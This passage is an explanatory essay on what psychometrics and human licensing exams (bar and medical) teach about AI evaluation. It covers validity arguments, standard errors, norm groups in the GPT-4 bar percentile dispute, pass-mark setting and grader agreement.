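# What Human Examinations and Professional Licensing Teach about Evaluating AI

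## What a test score claims and how examinations were standardised

A standardised test is an examination that all candidates take under the same conditions and that markers score by the same rules. Universities use such tests to admit students, employers use them to choose staff, and states use them to decide who may practise law or medicine, fly an aircraft or drive a car. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, have spent more than a century developing statistics and arguments about what conclusions a score can support. In the 2020s AI developers began to give the same examinations to large language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. Researchers have also written hundreds of tests for these models, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

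People give examinations to learn something beyond the answers themselves. An imaginary written paper for electricians has 100 questions, which test builders call items. One item asks for the thinnest copper wire normally allowed on a 30-ampere household circuit in the United States. A candidate correctly picks 10 gauge from four options and earns a point. She gets 79 other items right, so her score is 80. The licensing board has set the pass mark, the lowest passing score, at 75, so it gives her a licence. She may now rewire houses without an examiner watching her work.

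The board has used pencil marks on a sheet to make a prediction about fires, and that inference could fail at several points. The candidate may have guessed the wire gauge. The 100 items may have happened to suit what she revised. She may know the right gauge but be unable to make a sound joint in a cramped loft, and a pass mark of 75 may be too low to keep people safe. The board wants to measure competence in electrical work. That competence is the construct, the ability or quality behind the score, and nobody can observe it directly. The score is evidence for it, and validity is how far that evidence supports the board's conclusion.

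### From the imperial examinations to multiple choice

China's imperial examinations for government office, the oldest large examination system, already had rules against biased marking. The Sui dynasty founded the examinations around the year 600, the Tang and Song dynasties extended them, and the Qing government abolished them in 1905. Song officials covered the candidates' names and had clerks copy out every script so that an examiner could not recognise a friend's handwriting. Under the Ming and Qing, candidates wrote the "eight-legged essay", a composition on the Confucian classics in a rigid form. A fixed form presumably makes essays easier to compare, but it also rewards mastery of the form, a trade-off that test builders have made ever since. Later Chinese critics blamed the essay for cultural stagnation.

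Britain adopted competitive examinations in the 1850s, first for the Indian Civil Service and then, after the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, gradually for government departments at home. The United States followed with the Pendleton Act of 1883. These reforms replaced patronage with examinations in which candidates sat the same paper on the same day, but the marks still came from one examiner's opinion of an essay.

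In 1888 Francis Edgeworth, an economist and statistician, asked how reliable an examiner's mark was. In "The Statistics of Examinations" he treated marking the way astronomers treated repeated sightings of a star. He defined a script's true mark as the average that many competent examiners would give it, and any one examiner's distance from that average as an error whose typical size could be calculated. The error hardly mattered for a candidate far above the cutoff, but for the many candidates bunched near it, winning or losing a post depended partly on chance.

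In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott of the University of Wisconsin sent copies of the same two English papers to high-school teachers and asked for marks out of 100. About 140 teachers replied, and the marks for one of the papers ranged from about 50 to the high 90s. Because marking English could be seen as a matter of taste, they repeated the exercise with a geometry paper. The spread was even wider, because teachers disagreed about how much to take off for a wrong step or an untidy figure.

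Multiple choice became the main solution to disagreement between markers. During the First World War, Frederick Kelly, in Kansas, published a reading test whose items had only one acceptable answer, so that two markers could hardly differ. The US Army tested well over a million recruits with group papers of this general kind in 1917 and 1918, the College Board gave its first Scholastic Aptitude Test in 1926, and by the end of the 1930s IBM was selling a machine that scored answer sheets. Multiple choice nearly removed the error that Edgeworth had studied. But it moved the judgement from the markers to the people who write the items and choose the key, and the tests no longer covered anything that a candidate cannot show by picking an option.

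### How much error a score carries

Even with a perfect marking machine, the electrician's 80 would contain some luck. Psychometricians write an observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average over many equivalent tests. Score reliability is how far scores would repeat with other items, on other occasions or with other graders. It is measured as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, so it runs from 0 to 1. For AI models, people also use "reliability" to mean system reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats the same kind of task or changes it slightly. A model's score can be measured precisely even if its performance is erratic.

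The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If the 100 items are a random draw from a large pool, and success on one item does not affect success on the next, the calculation takes one line. With a proportion correct p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80 correct out of 100 that gives

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = √0.0016 = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. A board that knows the reliability r of its test and the standard deviation s of its scores can take another route, s × √(1 − r). With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84 the result is again 4 points.

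The range of two standard errors either side of 80 runs from 72 to 88, which includes the pass mark of 75. A candidate who would get 70% of the whole pool right should fail, but still has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 75 on a given day. Adding items reduces the standard error slowly, and it takes 400 items to bring it down from 4 points to 2.

Those 4 points cover only the luck of which items came up, not the effects of a bad night's sleep, an error in the answer key or a pool that omits half the trade. They also apply only if the score is meant to estimate how the candidate would do on the whole pool. If the question is only how many of these 100 items the candidate got right, the answer is 80, with no sampling error. The report AI 800-3, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is built on this distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions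 and "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar ones. It illustrates the distinction with 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates item difficulty along with model performance, and finds that in many cases they measure the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. That advantage depends on specifying the regression correctly, as the trade publication ExecutiveGov notes in its account of the report.

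A score of 80 also needs a reference point. A percentile compares it with the scores of a particular set of test-takers, called the norm group, and the choice of group can change the result. A score of 80 might beat nine in ten first-year apprentices but only three in ten working electricians. A pass mark is instead based on a judgement about the competence the job requires, so in principle everyone or no one could pass.

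High reliability alone proves little about validity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. The models answered fairly consistently when the team reworded the items. But their sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with sexist and racist behaviour in practical tasks such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods, so the consistent answers evidently reflected something other than sexism or racism.

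### From valid tests to supported interpretations

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly treated validity as a property of a test and measured it by correlation. A test for typists was valid if its scores correlated with later typing speed. J. P. Guilford went as far as to write in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. This approach requires a trustworthy measure to compare the scores with. No such measure exists for anxiety or intelligence, because anything that could serve as one is another imperfect test.

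In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from a network of predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, its scores should rise before surgery, fall with treatment, agree with other signs of anxiety and have little to do with vocabulary. Each prediction that comes true supports interpreting the scores as anxiety, and each failure counts against the test, the theory or both. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that researchers validate a principle for drawing inferences from a test, not the test itself.

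In 1989 Samuel Messick brought the parts of validity together into one overall judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. He named two ways for a test to fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as when a written paper doesn't test an electrician's manual skill. Its scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as when long-winded questions lower the score of a good electrician who reads slowly. Messick also wanted the judgement to include the social consequences of testing, which remains contested. James Popham, among others, agreed that consequences matter but thought it confusing to treat them as part of validity.

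Messick's unified judgement gave working examiners little guidance on where to begin. From 1992 onwards, Michael Kane supplied a procedure in which the examiner writes down the chain of inferences that leads from the performance to the decision, then tests each one. The electrician's chain has four inferences.

1. Scoring takes the board from her answers to the number 80. This assumes a correct answer key, the same conditions for everyone and no copying. The evidence is mundane: key checks, invigilation and, for essays, a second marker.
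2. Generalisation goes from 80 on these items to the score she would average over all the items that the board might have set. Reliability and the standard error belong here, and so does the question whether the items sample the whole field.
3. Extrapolation goes from examination performance to work in real houses. A board can support it by studying what electricians do, and by comparing scores with later inspection results. The comparison is always lopsided, because those who fail never get to practise, and nobody sees how they would have done.
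4. The decision goes from her estimated competence to the licence. Here the board has to defend the pass mark, and show that licensing people above it and refusing those below does more good than harm. That depends on the cost of a fire and the cost of a shortage of electricians, which no item statistic contains.

The chain is only as strong as its weakest step, so ten thousand extra items would not make up for a gap in the third step. Kane also requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. The claim "She answered 80 of these 100 items correctly" needs only the first step.

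Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected in 2004 that all this had lost sight of the simple question of whether the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their account, a test that meets these conditions is valid, and whether someone should use it for licensing is a separate matter. They have a point, because a long, well-documented argument can hide the fact that nobody knows what produces the scores. The question of causes is also unsettled for language models, which may reach a right answer by routes that no human candidate would take. But a licensing board has to act before anyone has a causal theory of competence, and it can at least use Kane's chain to find the weak parts of its case.

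The argument view is now the official one in American testing. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition, which Jung and colleagues cite on validating tests, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A test that serves one purpose well therefore needs a new justification for another. The *Standards* lists five kinds of evidence: the content of the test, the processes by which people arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the scores, their relations with other variables, and the consequences of testing. Fairness is one of its three foundations, along with validity and reliability. It includes measurement invariance,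 the condition that people of equal ability have equal chances on each item whatever their group.

The *Standards* are not law, though courts and regulators consult them. They say that anyone who summarises a performance in a single total should show that the items are related closely enough for the total to be meaningful. Benchmark leaderboards consist of single totals, so this requirement applies directly to AI practice, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out.

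### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of benchmarks against these ideas. It started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an automatic screen by a small language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded how each article defined what its benchmark measured (the "phenomenon", roughly the construct), which tasks it set, how it scored them and what it concluded.

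Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Human examinations and other pre-existing sources supplied items to 38.2%. In 12.3%, all the items came from datasets chosen because they were readily available, and in another 27.0% some did. Most benchmarks still use Kelly's solution, with 81.3% relying on exact matching against a key for at least some of the scoring. Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence for construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

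That last figure is hard to excuse, because a standard error is easy to calculate. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, has 600 questions, and the best models get about 67% of them right. If we treat the questions as a random draw, the formula for the electrician's paper gives a standard error of roughly 2 points, so two models a point apart are practically tied.

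The review has its own weaknesses. It covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024. One reviewer did the main coding for each article. When the team had 46 articles read twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a problem similar to the one Starch and Elliott found in marking. Such errors could shift a percentage considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, in which nearly every article fell short somewhere.

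Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon;
- measure it and nothing else;
- sample the items so that they represent the task;
- acknowledge the limits of reused datasets;
- prepare for contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim to construct validity.

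Most of this would be familiar to an examination board. The advice on reused material is different, because an item can be sound for testing people but misleading for testing models. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still make mistakes with large numbers, and this would not show in its score.

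Bean and colleagues' worked example is GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school mathematics word problems, which its creators offered as a test of informal reasoning. It fits Kane's chain well. Scoring is simple, since each problem has a short answer to match against a key. Generalisation is shakier because models do markedly worse on fresh problems of the same kind, and Bean and colleagues take contamination as the likely cause. Generalisation would fail in the same way for a human candidate who had seen the exam paper in advance. On extrapolation, they accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but are doubtful when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Their judgement of validity therefore depends on how the scores are interpreted, which is consistent with the *Standards*.

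Outsiders can test such links only if they know how each model did on each item, but benchmark results are usually reported as a single percentage. Models released after June 2024 score higher on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, than models from before November 2023 scored on its easier predecessor, MMLU. Nobody can tell from the totals alone whether the models improved, the test became too easy or the answers leaked. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore argues that evaluators should routinely publish every response, and offers a repository of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that this is feasible. The obvious objection is that publishing the items makes leaks more likely. The paper considers this risk manageable compared with the harm of basing decisions on unexamined scores.

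AI evaluation does not yet have a document with the standing of the 2014 *Standards*. The nearest American attempt is a NIST draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft has three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. This order is sensible because evaluators decide what they want to know before they choose a test. The practices are voluntary, and NIST describes them as preliminary and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of evaluation. Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on capability. They asked NIST to make system reliability a separate objective, arguing that accuracy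 is necessary but not sufficient.

AI 800-2 appears to have still been a draft as of early December 2026. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, had already referred its readers to it in July for the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. The NIST centre responsible has changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 24 it opened a second draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a system adds to what its human user could already do.

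## The bar examination and the meaning of a percentile or a pass mark

Most American law graduates must pass a bar examination before they may represent clients. The highest court in each state decides whom to admit, and most states get their questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit organisation. NCBE produces the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), and candidates can transfer a UBE score from one participating state to another. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The claim that GPT-4 passed has held up much better than the claim about its percentile.

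### How the Uniform Bar Examination produces a score

The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, 2024). Six half-hour essays carry 120 points, and two 90-minute practical tasks carry the other 80. In each task, the candidate receives a file of facts and a small library of legal materials and must write a document, such as a memo, using only those materials. Most states set no minimum score for any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

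NCBE equates the multiple-choice scores, adjusting them for the difficulty of each exam. Each state marks its own essays. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) describes the official grading procedure. Graders are trained and have a detailed point sheet for every question. Before marking begins, they all grade the same 30 sample essays blind, ranking them by quality and then scoring them, usually out of six, until they all apply the scale the same way.

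The state then scales the essays to the multiple-choice part, so that both halves have about the same average and spread:

scaled essay score = MBE mean + MBE standard deviation × (raw score − raw mean) / raw standard deviation.

Suppose a state's candidates average 24 raw essay points with a standard deviation of 4, and 140 on the MBE with a standard deviation of 15. A candidate with 28 raw points is one standard deviation above the essay average, so her scaled essay score is 140 + 15 × (28 − 24)/4 = 155. This score is her position among that state's candidates, expressed in MBE points, so it would not change if every grader had been a point harsher. The method assumes that a group that does well on multiple choice writes correspondingly good essays. That is reasonable for a few hundred law graduates, but the method gives no obvious way to scale the essays of a single model that belongs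 to no group.

Each state also chooses its own pass mark. According to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), the UBE marks in July 2026 ran from 260 to 270. A candidate with 265 therefore passed in Utah (260) and Indiana (264) but failed in New York (266) and Texas (270). A state can also change its mark retroactively. Washington's supreme court lowered its UBE mark by six points, FindLaw reports, and people who had sat the examination since 2020 could reapply without retaking it if their old score now qualified.

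Pass rates are a poor guide to how strict a state is. Utah and Alabama both require a score of 260, but 89% of candidates passed in Utah in July 2026 and only 52% in Alabama. The gap was much smaller among first-time candidates, of whom 90% passed in Utah and 77% in Alabama. The published rates imply that about two in five of Alabama's candidates were repeating the examination, compared with hardly any in Utah.

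### The NextGen examination

In July 2026 ten jurisdictions replaced the UBE with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. It covers eight areas of law and seven skills, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation. NCBE (2026) selected these after a nationwide study of what lawyers do in their first three years. The new design is an attempt to strengthen extrapolation, the step in Kane's chain of inferences from examination performance to work. Fifty jurisdictions plan to adopt the new examination by July 2028, and the old UBE will be held for the last time in February 2028. NextGen candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate marks for multiple choice and writing (NCBE, September 2026).

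A computerised examination depends on the hall's network to give all candidates equal conditions. In *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), NCBE reports that 2,640 people completed the first sitting and 647 in Washington could not, because of a technical failure at the convention centre in Yakima. Network trouble also disrupted the first day at some sites in Maryland and Missouri. NCBE attributes these problems to the venues and maintains that its platform worked as designed. By December it had promised $50,000 to a reimbursement fund for the Washington candidates, according to Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*.

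Pass rates were similar to those a year earlier under the UBE. With pass marks between 610 and 616, 63% passed in Connecticut (58% a year earlier), 69% in Maryland (63%), 77% in Missouri (79%), and 80% in both Oregon (75%) and Idaho (81%). Washington's rate is hard to compare because so many of its candidates could not sit the examination. Steady pass rates are weak evidence that the new examination measures competence better, or even that it measures the same thing, because states can choose pass marks that keep the rates steady. Washington, for example, adjusted its old mark to create "parity" with the new scale. Two examinations could also each pass 75% of candidates but pass different people. NCBE reported in May 2026 that the scoring was stable and reliable in trials, but NCBE also develops the examination, and only the later careers of these candidates can show whether the skills tasks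 help it predict competence better.

### GPT-4 and the ninetieth percentile

Katz and colleagues ran the simulated examination, giving GPT-4 a full set of official multiple-choice questions and the essays and practical tasks from July 2022. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which converts to 157 points. Students on NCBE's practice platform averaged 68%. Two of the team, a law professor and a practising lawyer, graded the essays and practical tasks, and each part averaged 4.2 out of 6. The essays added 84 points and the practical tasks 56, bringing the total to 297. OpenAI reported 298, the figure that Martínez uses in his calculations.

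The highest UBE pass mark is now 270, so GPT-4's score of 297 is a comfortable pass wherever the UBE is used. The evidence for its percentile was much weaker. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE. In a footnote to the March 2023 draft of their paper, Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". That administration was the February 2019 bar examination in Illinois.

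February is an unusual month to choose because most law students graduate in spring and take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. NCBE (2026) put the national MBE average at 131.2 in February 2026, and the July average was 140.7. On the Illinois charts, converted to the UBE scale, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

An invented example shows how much the norm group matters. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a percentile depends only on how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean. In a February-like pool with a mean of 260 and a standard deviation of 27, a score of 297 is (297 − 260)/27 = 1.37 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 91st percentile. In a July-like pool with a mean of 283 and a standard deviation of 28, the same score is (297 − 283)/28 = 0.5 standard deviations above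 the mean, at about the 69th percentile. The difference of 22 percentile points comes entirely from the norm group.

Removing the people who failed lowers the percentile again. With a pass mark of 270, about 32% of the July-like pool fail and another 37% pass with less than 297. So 37 of every 68 people who pass score below 297, which puts that score at about the 55th percentile of new lawyers.

Martínez did the same with real data. He used the Illinois chart for July candidates. For first-time candidates, he doubled NCBE's average MBE score of 143.8, since scaling gives the essay half about the same average. He worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass mark and pass rate. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers.

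| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez gives the overall figure in the last row as the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his results. The lower figure fits his inputs better. If a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile of a pool averaging 287.6, the standard deviation is about 34, and among those who scored at least 270, 298 is at about the 45th percentile. All the figures for first-time and successful candidates assume normal distributions and an estimated spread, so they could be off by several points. The essay column is more informative, since writing is closer to a lawyer's daily work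 than answering multiple-choice questions.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had discarded high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with pre-pandemic candidates, whose education had not been disrupted. They also promised to correct misunderstandings in the final version. A stronger pre-pandemic pool would make the comparison stricter, but that seems unlikely to offset an 18-point gap between the February and July medians. OpenAI declined to comment when Tech Brew (2024) asked about Martínez's findings.

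The essay score is uncertain. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with "representative good answers" published by state bars, but the marks those answers received are unknown. They had neither NCBE's training nor its calibration exercise, and acknowledged that they could not replicate the official process. They also gave GPT-4 one lightly reworded sub-question at a time, whereas human candidates must handle the whole question. They then converted 4.2 out of 6 proportionally into 84 of 120 points and 56 of 80. A state would first have placed the raw marks among those of its own candidates. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 had scored nine points lower on the essay half, it would have fallen from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half. It would still have passed overall.

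He confirmed the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of the questions correctly over 50 runs. His margin of error is about 0.9 points either way, but it applies only to GPT-4's performance on those 200 questions. For a new set of 200 questions, the formula from the electrician's examination gives a standard error of about 3 points. The wording of the instructions mattered more. A bare request to answer the question produced 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples produced 79.5%. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half. Human candidates all get the same instructions, so their percentiles don't involve this choice.

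Even a correct percentile would be an odd measure of legal ability, because bar candidates gain nothing by scoring above the pass mark. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Alexander (2024) reports that Martínez compared candidates with recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and have no reason to train to run it in six. A model may therefore outscore candidates because they studied only enough to pass.

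These results no longer describe current AI. Anthropic reported in March 2024 that its Claude 3 Opus model got 85% of MBE questions right. In 2025 law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 model eight of their final examinations, and its grades ranged from B to A+, which suggests that the weakness in essays had largely gone. Developers have since moved on to harder tests, so even these results probably understate what the best models of 2026 would score on a bar paper. The dispute is still useful as a lesson about norm groups, because a better model does not correct a poorly chosen comparison group.

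### Setting a pass mark with a borderline candidate

The best-known procedure for setting a pass mark is named after William Angoff, an American psychometrician who described it in 1971 and credited the idea to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. A panel of experienced practitioners agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent enough for a licence. Each member then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a person would answer correctly. The sum of a member's estimates is the score that member expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the recommended pass mark.

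If the estimates for four items are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, they sum to 2.6 correct answers out of 4, so the pass mark is 65%. Panels usually work in rounds, in which the judges compare their estimates, look at how real candidates did on the items and revise. Any remaining disagreement among the judges gives the pass mark its own standard error. If ten judges' marks have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their average has a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

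The method's weakness is that the judges are guessing about an imaginary person. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked school teachers to estimate how their own borderline pupils would do on a test the pupils then took. Even these teachers, who knew the pupils well, were inaccurate. Defenders answer that a board that passes the top 70%, or keeps last year's mark, also makes a judgement about what competence requires, but does not record its reasons.

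The panel only recommends a pass mark. In California, whose examination has its own scale, the supreme court kept the pass mark at 1,440 after a standard-setting study in 2017 and lowered it to 1,390 in 2020. NCBE publishes a recommended range for NextGen, and each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. The panel's item estimates don't cover everything a court has to consider, which includes the supply of lawyers, the burden on candidates and the harm bad lawyers can do.

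It is not clear what a borderline model would be. Judges on a bar panel can picture a weak new lawyer because they have met some, but nobody has watched a population of barely adequate legal models at work. A model's abilities in different subjects are also less likely to be correlated than a person's. GPT-4 answered 88% of the contracts questions correctly but only 61% of those on civil procedure, while the student averages for the seven subjects lay between 59% and 72%. In torts, it ranked the correct answer last of the four options about 15% of the time. A judge who knows which items are easy or hard for borderline graduates cannot assume that the same items would be easy or hard for a model.

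The estimate of 0.6 is ambiguous too. For people, it means that 60 of 100 borderline candidates would know the answer. For a single model, it might mean success in 60% of repeated attempts, or consistent success on one wording of the question and consistent failure on another. These differences in reliability would matter a good deal to a client. Finally, a bar exam score of 270 was never meant to be sufficient on its own. The pass mark applies to people who have nearly all finished law school and passed a character review.

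AI companies decide differently whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, puts a model at the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The definition doesn't include a score, so company staff run a set of tests and judge whether the results, taken together, indicate that level. A licensing board turns away candidates who have not shown competence, whereas a cautious developer assumes that a model has a dangerous capability until tests rule it out. For this reason, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for them.

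Evaluators often compare models with human experts. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. This is another norm-group comparison. It shows that the model beat those experts on those questions, but not what score would indicate real help to a novice. An Angoff-style panel could at least address that directly by estimating how a model that was only just dangerous would do on each item. The estimates might be poor, but outsiders could see them and where the judges disagreed.

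### When graders disagree

An essay's mark depends on who grades it as well as on which questions happen to be asked. Agreement figures can overstate how consistent graders are. When the GMAT, the admission test for business schools, began using a computer program as its second essay marker in 1999, the program's developers reported that it differed from a human by more than one point on the six-point scale in fewer than 3% of cases, about the same rate as between two humans. Most essays get a middling mark, so a one-point tolerance covers much of the range in use.

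Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for agreement by chance. Suppose that two judges each pass 80% of essays. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, they gain 12 of the 32 possible percentage points above chance, so kappa is 12/32, or about 0.38, and their agreement may be mediocre. Kappa cannot be calculated for GPT-4's bar essays, because the two graders settled each mark together. However, Katz and colleagues showed selected answers to other lawyers, who assessed them at least as favourably as the graders had.

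Developers now use language models to judge other models' writing because human experts are slow and expensive. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement was lower on the harder material in GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, including legal work. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and the automated grader agreed with them on 66%. Model judges thus come close to the level of agreement among experts, but on GDPval that level was modest.

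Averaging is also less effective at reducing the errors of model judges. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges could favour an answer because it was longer or came first. If k graders each have an error variance of v, and their errors correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). Averaging ten graders cuts the variance to 10% of v if their errors are independent, but only to 55% if the correlation is 0.5, in which case adding more graders can never bring it below 50%. Ten runs of one judge model probably resemble the second case. Human graders who have trained together can also share a bias, but a bar examiner's point sheet at least records what they agreed to reward.

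Many evaluators do not measure agreement properly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate kinds of failure, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field. He proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for missing ratings and graded scales: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 where deployment or legal compliance depends on the score. The two stricter cut-offs are his own. He and three language models coded every paper, and they agreed well on whether a statistic was missing (alpha 0.83). They agreed less on the looser question of whether the reported statistics suited the design, where the share judged faulty ranged from 61% to 84% depending on the rater.

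### Bar scores and later practice

Even if graders agreed perfectly, better bar scores might not go with better lawyering. The most direct evidence comes from Nevada, where Jason Scott, Stephen Goggin and colleagues (2023) matched the bar results of newly admitted lawyers with ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, peers and judges. Neither the multiple-choice scores nor the essay scores correlated much with the ratings. However, the lawyers had all passed, and leaving out low scorers weakens any correlation. Ratings by colleagues are also noisy. The study gives little support for ranking lawyers by their scores, but it cannot show that people who failed would have done just as well.

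Professional discipline is a cruder outcome, and the findings differ. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller argued in 2019, using California data, that lower bar scores are associated with more discipline over a career, and that lowering the pass mark would therefore expose the public to more misconduct. They had to infer scores from information about law schools, so their result may partly reflect the kinds of practice that graduates of different schools enter. For example, a solo lawyer who handles clients' money faces more complaints than an associate in a large firm.

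Kyle Rozema (2021) studied four American states that had admitted graduates of their own law schools without a bar examination until they abolished the privilege in the 1980s. He compared lawyers admitted before and after the change. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. After a decade, the lawyers who had taken the examination were sanctioned slightly less often, and after two decades the difference was larger but still modest. It is strange for the effect of a test of competence at entry to appear only after ten years. But sanctions are mostly for neglect and dishonesty, and a lawyer can give bad advice for years without receiving one.

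Critics of the examination conclude that states should watch new lawyers work. New Hampshire has admitted some graduates this way since the 2000s, through a two-year programme of practical courses and assessed portfolios at its law school. In a 2015 evaluation, the programme's students did better than recently admitted lawyers at interviewing actors who played clients. But the school selects students for the programme, so they may have been stronger to begin with. In 2024, Oregon opened a route in which law graduates complete 675 hours of paid, supervised legal work and submit a portfolio for bar examiners to grade. The portfolio includes written work and records of client meetings and negotiations.

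Such a portfolio is much closer to the job than 200 multiple-choice questions are, so examiners have less to infer about how a candidate will practise. But it is also less standardised. One candidate may draft simple wills for a patient supervisor while another handles contested evictions for a busy one. The supervisor who vouches for the work is also the candidate's employer. The bar examiners who grade the portfolio are independent of both candidate and supervisor, but they cannot make the cases equally hard.

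## Medical licensing examinations and the step from exam to patient

Oregon's portfolios include new lawyers' work with real clients. American medical licensing exams at first used real patients, but later stopped, largely because the marks were so unreliable. States started to license doctors formally after a Supreme Court decision in 1889, according to *The Route to the USMLE* (2014). In 1915 reformers founded the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a private body, to write one exam that every state could accept. Ten candidates took the first NBME exam in Washington in 1916, according to WHYY's *100 years later, medical licensing exam still a herculean task*.

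### From the bedside to the standardised patient

That first examination lasted nearly a week. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) describes its practical part. Each candidate examined three hospital patients, spending 80 minutes on a "long case" and 20 minutes on each of two short ones, and took an oral examination on the long case. Candidates also stitched a piece of dog intestine, and the examiners tested the seam under water pressure. These tasks were very close to a doctor's work, but one candidate might draw a patient with typhoid and the next a patient with an aortic aneurysm, so their marks were hardly comparable. The fee also rose from $5 to $80, almost $2,000 in today's money, and only 701 people earned the board's diploma in its first decade.

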